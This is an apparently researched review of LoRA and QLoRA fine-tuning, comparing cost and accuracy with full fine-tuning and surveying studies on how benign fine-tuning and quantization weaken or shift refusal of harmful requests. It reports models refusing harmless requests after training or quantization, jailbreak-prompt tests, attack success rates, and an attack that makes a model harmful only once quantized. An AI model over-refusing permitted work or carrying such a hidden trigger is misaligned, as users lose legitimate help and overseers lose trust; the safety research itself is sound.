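LoRA needs less arithmetic than full fine-tuning but does not always run faster. For each token, full fine-tuning uses an N by N weight matrix three times: to compute the layer's output, to pass the gradient back to the layer's input, and to find the correction for the weights themselves. Each use costs N² multiplications. LoRA skips the correction for the frozen weights and adds 6NR multiplications for an adapter of rank R. Its share of the cost of full fine-tuning is therefore

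(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N.

With N = 4,096, this is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The derivation comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab of when LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning. The derivation leaves out the comparison of tokens within attention, which can take a lot of computation for long texts.

Biderman and colleagues measured about 15% fewer tokens per second with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at a given batch size. The adapter adds many small operations, and they used a standard library without optimising it. QLoRA must also convert the 4-bit weights back to higher precision, but Dettmers and colleagues report no loss of speed against full 16-bit fine-tuning. They trained a 33-billion-parameter chat model in under 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory.

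### The first comparisons with 16-bit training

In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues claimed that QLoRA preserved the full performance of 16-bit fine-tuning, but they ran full fine-tuning themselves only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. They tested the models on a collection of written instructions and scored the outputs by their overlap with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.9 with full fine-tuning, 55.4 with 16-bit LoRA and 55.3 with QLoRA. An 11-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 with QLoRA, and the only full fine-tuning result they had for it was an earlier score of 62.0.

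"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" compared QLoRA with 16-bit LoRA on models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Both methods averaged about 53% across four model sizes and two training datasets. LoRA on a base model in an ordinary 4-bit floating-point format scored 52.2%, so QLoRA's NF4 format seems to have recovered most of a one-point loss.

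MMLU was a weak test of fine-tuning, however. The same four models averaged 50.8% with no fine-tuning, and most of the gain came from the smallest model. The 65-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after training on one of the two datasets. If training barely changes a score, the score will show little difference between two training methods. Biderman and colleagues cite later work in which QLoRA fell short of full fine-tuning on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

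### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman and colleagues chose harder tasks, training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming and mathematics. They used either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instruction datasets of 73 and 103 million tokens. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tried LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. To measure learning, they used school-level mathematics problems and programming problems scored by whether the solution ran correctly. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on three tests of common sense and elementary science.

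The table gives the best target score for each method. The general scores come from selected points in training, which are not always the points where the target score was best.

| Training data | Target: full | Target: LoRA, rank 256 | General: full | General: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
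| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA performed much worse than full fine-tuning when trained on raw text, and matched it on instruction data only at a high rank. After four passes through the code instructions, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Describing the weight changes from full fine-tuning on raw code required a rank 10 to 100 times higher than usual LoRA settings. This may explain why low ranks struggled, although a simpler change might have worked equally well.

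LoRA preserved much more general knowledge than full fine-tuning after training on code, but barely more after training on mathematics. A model that changes less will forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that have learned equally well. LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code instructions and forgot less, but full fine-tuning gave a better balance of learning and forgetting on mathematics instructions. Biderman and colleagues also tried restraining full fine-tuning on the code instructions with two standard methods, weight decay and dropout, and neither protected general knowledge as well as LoRA.

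*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when both methods fit the new task equally well, but more at high learning rates. Even at ordinary settings, plain LoRA substantially lowered performance on the model's earlier domain in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025). Penalizing changes to the weights most important to that domain recovered about 4 percentage points.

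### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one dataset of general instructions and one of worked reasoning, varying the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every case. For this training, it mainly measured log loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct next token. High-rank LoRA followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks did too at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened.

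Its explanation is capacity. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary training text takes roughly 1 bit per token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, rank-256 adapters on all layers have 0.70 billion parameters, enough to store about 1.4 billion bits. If the adapters on Biderman and colleagues' similar-sized model had about the same capacity, the 20 billion tokens of raw text needed about fourteen times that much, while either instruction dataset fitted easily.

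This count is only a rough guide, since learning a skill takes less storage than memorising every example. It also doesn't explain why LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 8 points on code at rank 64, where the capacity would be about 350 million bits, several times what the 73 million tokens of code instructions required. On the larger mathematics dataset, the same rank came within 2 points of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer than code to what the model learned in pretraining. A task further from that knowledge seems to need a larger change to the weights, even with less data.

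Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. The model produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, so each attempt provides at most one bit of information. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter, which has about 3 million parameters, matched full fine-tuning.

The placement of adapters matters as much as their number of parameters. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward networks, although each set had about 250 million parameters. Biderman and colleagues also got most of their gains from adapting the feed-forward networks. Comparisons that follow the original LoRA recipe, which adapted only attention, therefore understate what LoRA can do.

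A poorly chosen learning rate can by itself produce a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so a test that uses the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes QLoRA's need for a higher rate to quantization noise, but LoRA on an unquantized model also needs a higher rate. In some tests, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

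Findings on the scaling constant α differ between studies. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks worked well only when α was twice the rank. At rank 256, an α of 512 clearly beat an α of 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32 for all ranks and could not improve on it. Dettmers and colleagues also held α fixed and reported that rank made no difference. Biderman and colleagues think the fixed α may have hidden the benefit of higher ranks.

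### Four bits and fewer

In recent comparisons, quantizing the base model to four bits lowered accuracy by anywhere from zero to about two and a half points. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports a negligible difference across repeated runs on small models, with average accuracies of 74.69 for QLoRA and 74.80 for 16-bit LoRA. Zhou and colleagues trained four models on general instructions and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. QLoRA scored lower on all four models.

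| Model | LoRA, 16-bit base | QLoRA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.94% | 67.45% | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 65.40% | 64.43% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 71.33% | 69.01% | 2.32 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 65.53% | 62.89% | 2.64 |

These figures don't include the variation between runs, which can be as large as the smaller losses. In the AQLoRA tests, a new method scored 1.1 points higher than QLoRA with one random seed, but only 0.3 points higher on average across three. Even so, losses on four models are hard to explain by chance alone.

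*Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) reports a more sensitive test. Three models, with 0.6, 1 and 3 billion parameters, had to work out what a user wanted and extract the details. Without fine-tuning, they got almost no requests entirely right. After 16-bit fine-tuning, they got 57.9, 63.1 and 66.2% entirely right, respectively. QLoRA with a separate 16-bit adapter reached 57.2, 63.4 and 65.2%. Merging that adapter into the 4-bit weights reduced all three scores to zero, an extreme case of the merging problem.

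LoRA works less well when the aim is to recover accuracy lost to rounding across the whole model. *QATFactory* (2026) describes training a quantized 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to match the output probabilities of its full-precision original. Average benchmark accuracy was 68.9% when all the weights could change, 68.0% with the best LoRA setting, which was rank 4, and 67.6% with rank 256. The higher rank probably failed to help for the same reason that LoftQ can cancel only part of the rounding error.

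Below four bits, the errors grow quickly. On an evenly spaced 2-bit grid, the earlier example weights of 0.62, −0.35, 0.08, −0.91 and 0.27 would become 0.91, 0, 0, −0.91 and 0. Going from four bits to two saves at most another 1.75 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, so it makes sense mainly where memory is very tight.

At this level, the adapter's starting values become important, as LoftQ's results at two bits showed. In *CLoQ*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose starting values that bring each layer's output close to the original model's, and they also report the largest gains at two bits. *On-the-Fly Adaptation to Quantization* (2025) tests a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 2.5 to 4 bits. Its method, which adjusts the adapter to the chosen bit-widths, gave steady results at ranks 32 to 128, while a single adapter shared between bit-widths gave sharply fluctuating results at 2.5 bits.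 The bit-width at which fine-tuning fails therefore depends on the method and is not fixed at three bits.

Accuracy loss also depends on which layers lose precision. Zhou and colleagues used a search program to choose 2, 4 or 8 bits and a LoRA rank of 4, 8 or 16 for every layer. The chosen models averaged less than four bits and either beat 16-bit LoRA or came within 0.11 points of it. The search often gave higher ranks to layers with fewer bits, which suggests that the adapters were compensating for rounding. The quality of the quantized model before fine-tuning predicted its quality afterwards poorly, with a correlation of 0.46 across 30 combinations.

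### What the benchmarks leave out

All these comparisons measure performance on the target task, general ability or fit to the training text. None of them measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a method can look lossless even though refusal has changed. Even measures of usefulness can disagree. Dettmers and colleagues found that their 65-billion-parameter model scored highest on MMLU, at 63.9%, after training on FLAN v2, a large collection of language tasks. But when an automated judge rated that model as a chatbot, it received only 48% of ChatGPT's score. The version trained on a small set of human conversations scored lower on MMLU, at 62.2%, but received 99% of ChatGPT's score from the judge.

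The tests of forgetting also could not measure the loss of refusals, because Biderman and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2, which had no trained refusals to lose. Their finding that LoRA preserves more common sense and elementary science may or may not extend to refusal, which a model learns later and from different data. Dettmers and colleagues noticed a change in refusal only by reading their chat model's replies. It sometimes declined harmless instructions, such as a request to reverse the words of a sentence, for no apparent reason.

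## Safety tests of parameter-efficient fine-tuning without quantization

Early evidence that harmless training data can weaken refusal came from full fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on everyday instructions. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on some of the same data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5, meaning the model fully carried out the request.

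| Training data | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama 2 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama 2 | 0% | 18.8% |

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct also includes images. Training lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data. Even the smallest rise, 11.5 points for Llama 2 on Dolly, has a 95% interval of about 8 to 15 points, so the choice of 330 requests cannot explain it.

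Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, but training for more epochs did not. On Alpaca, the harmfulness rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 31.8% after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. They suggest that the model overfitted the training examples, which also made it worse at answering harmful requests. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently lost more protection than other categories.

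Qi and colleagues also tried some PEFT methods in a supplementary test. Taraghi and colleagues cite them as reporting that some may disrupt safety even more than full fine-tuning, even though PEFT trains far fewer values.

### Four PEFT methods on four models

Taraghi and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They applied LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose these methods and models mainly because people often use them on Hugging Face, a large public model repository. They trained the models on about 20,800 examples from each of two cleaned conversation datasets, UltraChat and UltraFeedback.

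Six training recipes differed in dataset, learning rate, number of epochs and type of training. Some used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Others used direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Gemma could not be trained with DPO for technical reasons. Three repeats of each combination gave 264 models. Taraghi and colleagues discarded 10 that produced invalid probabilities and 19 that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, which left 235.

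The tests reused the 330 harmful requests from 2023. The safety score is the percentage of replies that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled safe. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 93.9, Gemma 92.1, Qwen 83.9 and Mistral 55.2. Mistral's developer had released its model without specific safety training.

Across all the fine-tuned models, the safety score fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, as gains and losses largely offset each other. IA3 raised safety significantly, while prompt tuning and P-tuning lowered it significantly. LoRA's gain was just short of significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.059), although the paper's summary describes the gains from both LoRA and IA3 as significant. IA3 was also the most consistent method, with a standard deviation of 3.08 points, and P-tuning was the least consistent, at 10.88.

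Gemma was the only model whose safety fell significantly on average. Mistral varied the most, with a standard deviation of 14.81 points. It often became safer with IA3 or LoRA but had the largest losses with P-tuning. Mistral's low starting score left it plenty of room to improve, which Llama did not have. The gains from adapters may therefore partly show a weakly trained model learning to refuse, which is different from a well-trained model keeping its existing refusals.

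Llama appeared to be the most stable model across methods, but this result depends partly on which models remained in the analysis. The design included 18 versions of Llama with prompt tuning. Thirteen were among the 19 models that Taraghi and colleagues discarded as incoherent, and at least two more had failed earlier, so at most three were left. Removing unusable models makes sense for studying what people would deploy, but it leaves very little evidence about how prompt tuning affects Llama's safety.

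The choice of dataset, learning rate and number of epochs had no consistent effect. Supervised fine-tuning produced more varied results (standard deviation 9.85 points) than DPO (3.45 points), and only the models trained with supervised fine-tuning differed significantly from the original models.

Averages also hid losses in particular categories. P-tuning lowered safety in all 11 categories and prompt tuning in seven, while each adapter method improved six. The steepest average losses were in fraud, adult content and child abuse content, although the original models had handled the last two especially well. Malware was the only category to improve significantly, whereas Qi and colleagues had found it among the most vulnerable. Mistral may account for some of this difference because its malware score started at only 13.3. Each category has 30 requests, so changing one label moves a model's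 category score by 3.3 points.

### Rank, prompt length and a second judge

The main experiments used LoRA at rank 4, well below the ranks of 16 to 256 that Biderman and colleagues used to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. A low rank might make LoRA look safer than it is in normal use. To check this, Taraghi and colleagues trained another 84 models with different settings, using supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback for five epochs. The table shows the average change in safety, in points, across the four models.

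| Method | Settings | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 4, 8, 16 | +4.9, +6.1, +7.1 |
| IA3 | Two placements of the vectors | +1.0, +0.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 20, 50, 100 trained vectors | −6.3, −8.2, −13.2 |
| P-tuning | 20, 50, 100 trained vectors | −15.3, +2.3, +2.6 |

Raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 16 did not make the models less safe. But α stayed at 16, so the factor α/r, which scales the adapter's output, fell from 4 to 1. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of this scaling.

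P-tuning's result depended heavily on the length of the prompt. With 20 vectors, it caused the largest loss of safety in the table, but with 50 or 100 it caused a small gain. Taraghi and colleagues conclude that the settings change the size of the effects but do not overturn the general ranking of methods, although for P-tuning they also changed the direction of the average effect on safety. None of the differences in safety between settings was statistically significant, but tests with only four base models have little power to detect differences.

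They also gave 19,800 replies to a second judge, GPT-4.1. The two judges agreed on 86 to 93% of labels, depending on the method.

| Method | Unsafe, Llama Guard 2 | Unsafe, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| IA3 | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Prompt tuning | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors | 34.1% | 32.5% |

Both judges ranked the methods in the same order, but the gap between adapters and learned prompts was smaller with GPT-4.1's labels. The gap between IA3 and P-tuning, for example, fell from 16.3 to 11.4 points. GPT-4.1 did not label replies from the original models, so its labels support the ranking but cannot confirm that IA3 and LoRA made models safer.

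Finally, Taraghi and colleagues trained 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions, using only supervised fine-tuning at the lower learning rate. These models were significantly less safe than the original models, but their safety did not differ significantly from that of conversational models trained with matching settings. Learned prompts again accounted for the largest losses. This time they did not remove incoherent models, which may account for some of the measured decline.

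### Harm at different stages of training

Most developers do not choose the number of epochs at random. They save the model at several points in training and keep the version that performs best on the task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues built their experiments around this choice. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, using LoRA at 16-bit precision. Four of their five datasets had answers that a program could check:

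- GSM8K, school mathematics problems with worked solutions
- Science10k, science questions with reasoning
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter
- BoolQ, reading questions answered with "true" or "false".

The fifth was Alpaca. The researchers tried ranks 16 and 64, with adapters either on all linear layers or only on the query and value matrices, and saved each model after each of five epochs. To measure safety, they gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four test sets and had Llama Guard 3 label the replies.

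The table gives the share of replies that the judge labelled harmful. For each combination of model and dataset, it shows the version with the highest task accuracy.

| Training data | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 4B | Qwen, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| GSM8K | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
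| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

After fine-tuning on GSM8K or Science10k, where models write out full answers, the two 8-billion-parameter models' rates of harmful replies changed by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. With 1,840 requests, the 95% interval for such a difference extends about 1.5 points either side, so these changes are hard to tell from noise. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started with by far the highest rate of harmful replies, became much safer after fine-tuning on either dataset.

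Harm generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. Averaged over the LoRA settings, only the smallest Llama model ended more harmful than it began. Versions from later epochs were usually the most accurate, so a developer would probably choose one of them. A test after one epoch, as in the main experiments of Qi and colleagues, could therefore measure a model when it is close to its most harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not explain why safety recovered.

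Other recent results are mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on GSM8K with ordinary LoRA substantially reduced their safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same problems and found only a small change. *RefusalGuard* proposes a method for preventing such losses and uses ordinary LoRA as the baseline for that method to beat. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, benign LoRA training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate from 82% to 95%.

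### Incoherent replies and conflicting judges

The largest numbers in the table above, those for Qwen on ARC, come mostly from the single-letter replies that Llama Guard misclassified as harmful. When asked for help destroying evidence of a murder, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", which Llama Guard also marked as unsafe. The original model had started by refusing but then gave some advice. Its reply received the same label, even though it was more useful to a criminal.

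Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the incoherence of the replies by their perplexity, which is high when a separate language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text poorly. As perplexity rose, so did the average rate of harm measured with Llama Guard. They recommend publishing perplexity alongside any safety score for a fine-tuned model. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format of the training task. A model that answers only with letters could still pick a harmful option from a list, and the usual open-ended requests would not reveal this.

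Judges can give conflicting results even for fluent replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues evaluated the models trained on Alpaca with Llama Guard, which measures harm, and with a judge trained to detect whether a reply complies with the request. Compliance was generally more common than harm. For the smallest Llama model, harm fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. Further training could therefore appear to have made the model safer or less safe, depending on the judge.

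The choice of requests had a similar effect. After training on GSM8K, the larger Llama model had a harm rate well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests, but a higher rate than the original on 500 requests from the BeaverTails dataset. The same judge scored both sets of responses.

### Variation between runs

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data produces two models that differ in safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* by repeating every training run with five random seeds, which determine the random choices in training. They used LoRA to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca. After each of five epochs, they tested the models on SORRY-Bench and recorded the attack success rate (ASR).

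Fine-tuning raised the ASR substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The variation was largest for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where the ASR was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. A 9-point difference between two training methods could therefore be due to chance if each was run only once.

Randomness in how a model picks tokens adds further variation. A setting called temperature controls it. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable ones more likely. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the results generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned Llama, given the same request for an insult against Asian students twice, criticised the user in one reply and wrote racist abuse in the other. On average, Llama was more harmful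 at 0.7 than at zero, although the ranges across seeds overlapped. Temperature made no visible difference to Mistral.

The refusal rate also did not measure how bad the harmful replies were. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of replies that complied with requests involving hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's replies became more toxic on average, while the average toxicity of Llama's replies barely changed, even though Llama complied more often.

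In these experiments, the ASR rose or stayed at its higher level as training continued, and it did not recover as it had for Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The two groups may have observed different stages of the same process. Fraser and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 64 examples, which gives about 1,140 updates over five epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a rate ten times as high and usually batches of 16, which gives about 800 updates on Alpaca in the first epoch. Measured by learning rate multiplied by number of updates, all five epochs in the earlier study amount to less training than one epoch in the later one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the models and judges also differed.

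### The influence of the training data

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from the new data or from the process of fine-tuning. They replaced the answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca with ones the Llama model had written itself, then fine-tuned the model on them. The ASR was only slightly higher than the original model's, and far lower than after training on the datasets' own answers. After one epoch on the Dolly questions, it was lower than before training.

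They conclude that the novelty of the content matters more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. But a model already assigns high probability to the kind of answer it would write, so training on such answers produces small gradients and probably changes the weights less. The experiment cannot show whether refusal survived because the content was familiar or because the update was small.

It is also unclear how much safety behaviour these models had before fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the base versions. If they used base models, part of the rise in ASR could come from the models learning to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones, rather than from losing trained refusals.

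Hosted services make the effect of the data harder to isolate. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the resulting model was safer on average than the original, the opposite of what happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. According to the service's log, OpenAI had checked the new model against its usage policies before releasing it to them. OpenAI may also have added other protections during or after training, so this result is weak evidence of how fine-tuning alone affects safety.

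Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between their two conversation datasets, or between conversation and code. However, both conversation datasets had been carefully cleaned, and the code dataset used the same instruction format. The starting model made a larger difference, but a strong initial score did not guarantee stability. Gemma and Llama started within two points of each other, yet only Gemma declined significantly. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model started with a weak score and did not decline further on mathematics and science.

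### The missing full-precision comparison

Fraser and colleagues tested quantized models. They loaded both models in four bits before training the LoRA adapters, much as QLoRA does, but did not train 16-bit copies for comparison. The runs with self-written answers also used rounding and LoRA but caused little harm, so neither step alone is enough to produce the large rise seen with the original answers. Rounding could still have made the models more sensitive to new data.

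Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained at 16 bits and did not repeat the runs on quantized copies. Comparing their results with those of Fraser and colleagues would not isolate the effect of quantization, because the two studies also differ in learning rate, datasets and most of their models. Qi and colleagues and Taraghi and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models without testing quantization. These experiments therefore cannot show whether the same training does more damage to a quantized model than to its full-precision original.

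## Safety tests of quantization without fine-tuning

QLoRA trains an adapter on a model that is already quantized. If quantization itself weakens refusal, part of the safety loss measured after training was present before it. Several researchers tested quantized models without fine-tuning in 2026, and their results range from fewer harmful replies to the loss of most refusals.

### Two changes in opposite directions

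Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, converting each 16-bit original to 8 bits, a default 4-bit format and several others. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. In each test, Kaya gave the same prompts to the original and the quantized copy. The models always picked their most probable token, so repeating a run with the same weights gave identical text.

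Kaya used two settings. In the forced start, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant reply, and Kaya measured how often it continued with harmful content. In the free start, the model received jailbreak prompts and began its own reply. Kaya first tried 200 of these prompts, then used 400 new ones for the final test. A language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of replies that did so at 4 bits.

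| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant. In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45.0% of the prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits (95% interval for the drop: about 6 to 14 points). Only the original complied with 54 of the prompts, and only the 4-bit copy complied with another 13. In the forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% (interval for the rise: about 3 to 10 points). Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either setting. Its free-start rate rose by 10 points on the 200 trial prompts but by only 3.8 on the new ones, so the trial alone would have overstated the change.

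The 8-bit copies served as a control. Only 7 to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the original models' replies word for word, and some labels changed with the wording, but no model's forced-start rate changed by more than 1.2 points. If Kaya had counted changed labels instead of comparing rates, even the 8-bit copies would have looked unsafe. The two significant 4-bit results were changes in the rate itself, not only in individual labels.

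The size of the rise in Qwen2.5-3B's rate is less certain. Kaya labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without seeing which version of the model had produced them, and found a rise of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B, with an interval of 6 to 33. The tests stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and many replies began to comply shortly before that point. Kaya counted those replies as harmful, whereas the judge usually required the harmful content itself. Both sets of labels show a rise, but Kaya was the only human annotator.

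The 4-bit Llama's drop in compliance came with more refusals of some harmless requests. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests barely changed. The wording of a prompt seems to trigger the extra refusals, and some legitimate users would encounter them. This comparison was exploratory, and Kaya did not correct it for multiple testing.

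### Artificial errors of the same size

There are two ways to explain these changes. Refusal might be so delicate that any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would push a given model in the same direction. Alternatively, the outcome might depend on exactly which weights the rounding raised and which it lowered. Kaya separated the two explanations by building 16-bit models with artificial errors. Applied to the five example weights from the opening section, the main versions would look like this:

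| Version | Weights |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.62, −0.35, 0.08, −0.91, 0.27 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.65, −0.39, 0.13, −0.91, 0.26 |
| Mirrored error | 0.59, −0.31, 0.03, −0.91, 0.28 |
| Shuffled error | 0.61, −0.30, 0.08, −0.88, 0.23 |
| Half the error | 0.635, −0.37, 0.105, −0.91, 0.265 |

Mirroring reverses every change rounding made. Shuffling keeps the five changes but applies them to different weights. Kaya made three shuffled versions of each model and another three with random noise of the same overall size. Two more versions had the real error at half and double strength. As a check, Kaya also added the unaltered error to the 16-bit weights, which reproduced both shifts to within about 1.4 points.

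| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled and random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the shuffled and random errors hardly changed the behaviour of either model, unlike real rounding, so the size of the disturbance alone did not decide the outcome. The mirrored errors test whether a model shifts in the same direction whatever the disturbance. Both estimates changed sign when Kaya reversed the error. Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for the real 4-bit copy. In the scaled versions, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the real error.

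The case is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Compliance in Llama's three shuffled versions changed by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, an average of almost half the real effect. In its noise versions, it changed by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. Up to a third of Llama's drop may therefore be a general response to disturbance. Six artificial errors per model give only a rough idea of the effect of errors this size. But they show that an arbitrary error can shift compliance by 6 or 7 points in either direction, so two 4-bit copies of one model could plausibly differ by that much because they round differently.

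These tests concern ordinary quantization. Kaya also cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once someone quantizes it.

### Tests on more models

Kaya's 4-bit formats did not include NF4, the one that QLoRA uses. Abbas and colleagues tested it on eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using the 520 AdvBench requests. Measured with their repaired keyword detector, the refusal rate fell significantly in four models, by 4.0, 6.2, 9.8 and 18.5 percentage points, and changed by no more than 1.2 points in the other four. WildGuard, their more accurate classifier, gave the same direction of change for all eight.

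For very small models, the QLoRA starting point can therefore be noticeably less safe than the original. The effect on refusals of harmless requests was just as uneven. The average rate across models hardly changed, going from 18.6% to 19.1%, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and fell by 15.2 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, ran the largest of these experiments. They tested nine chat models from six families at three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where the rate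 rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature had a larger effect on the stability of individual decisions. For vulnerable models, Prasad and Pal's measure of instability reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average ASR changed little. They also checked whether quantization and temperature made each other's effects worse, the same kind of interaction that matters for fine-tuning and quantization. The combined effect was usually no larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

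In Kaya's tests with random sampling, two runs of the same 16-bit Llama gave different labels on 18.9% of forced-start prompts, while a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run differed on 19.4%. For that model, quantization added only 0.5 percentage points to the disagreement produced by sampling alone.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion from a smaller experiment. They tested Qwen3-4B with 300 prompts per benchmark and had another language model judge the replies. One benchmark measured how often Qwen3-4B complied with requests to deceive, and SORRY-Bench measured how often it fulfilled harmful requests.

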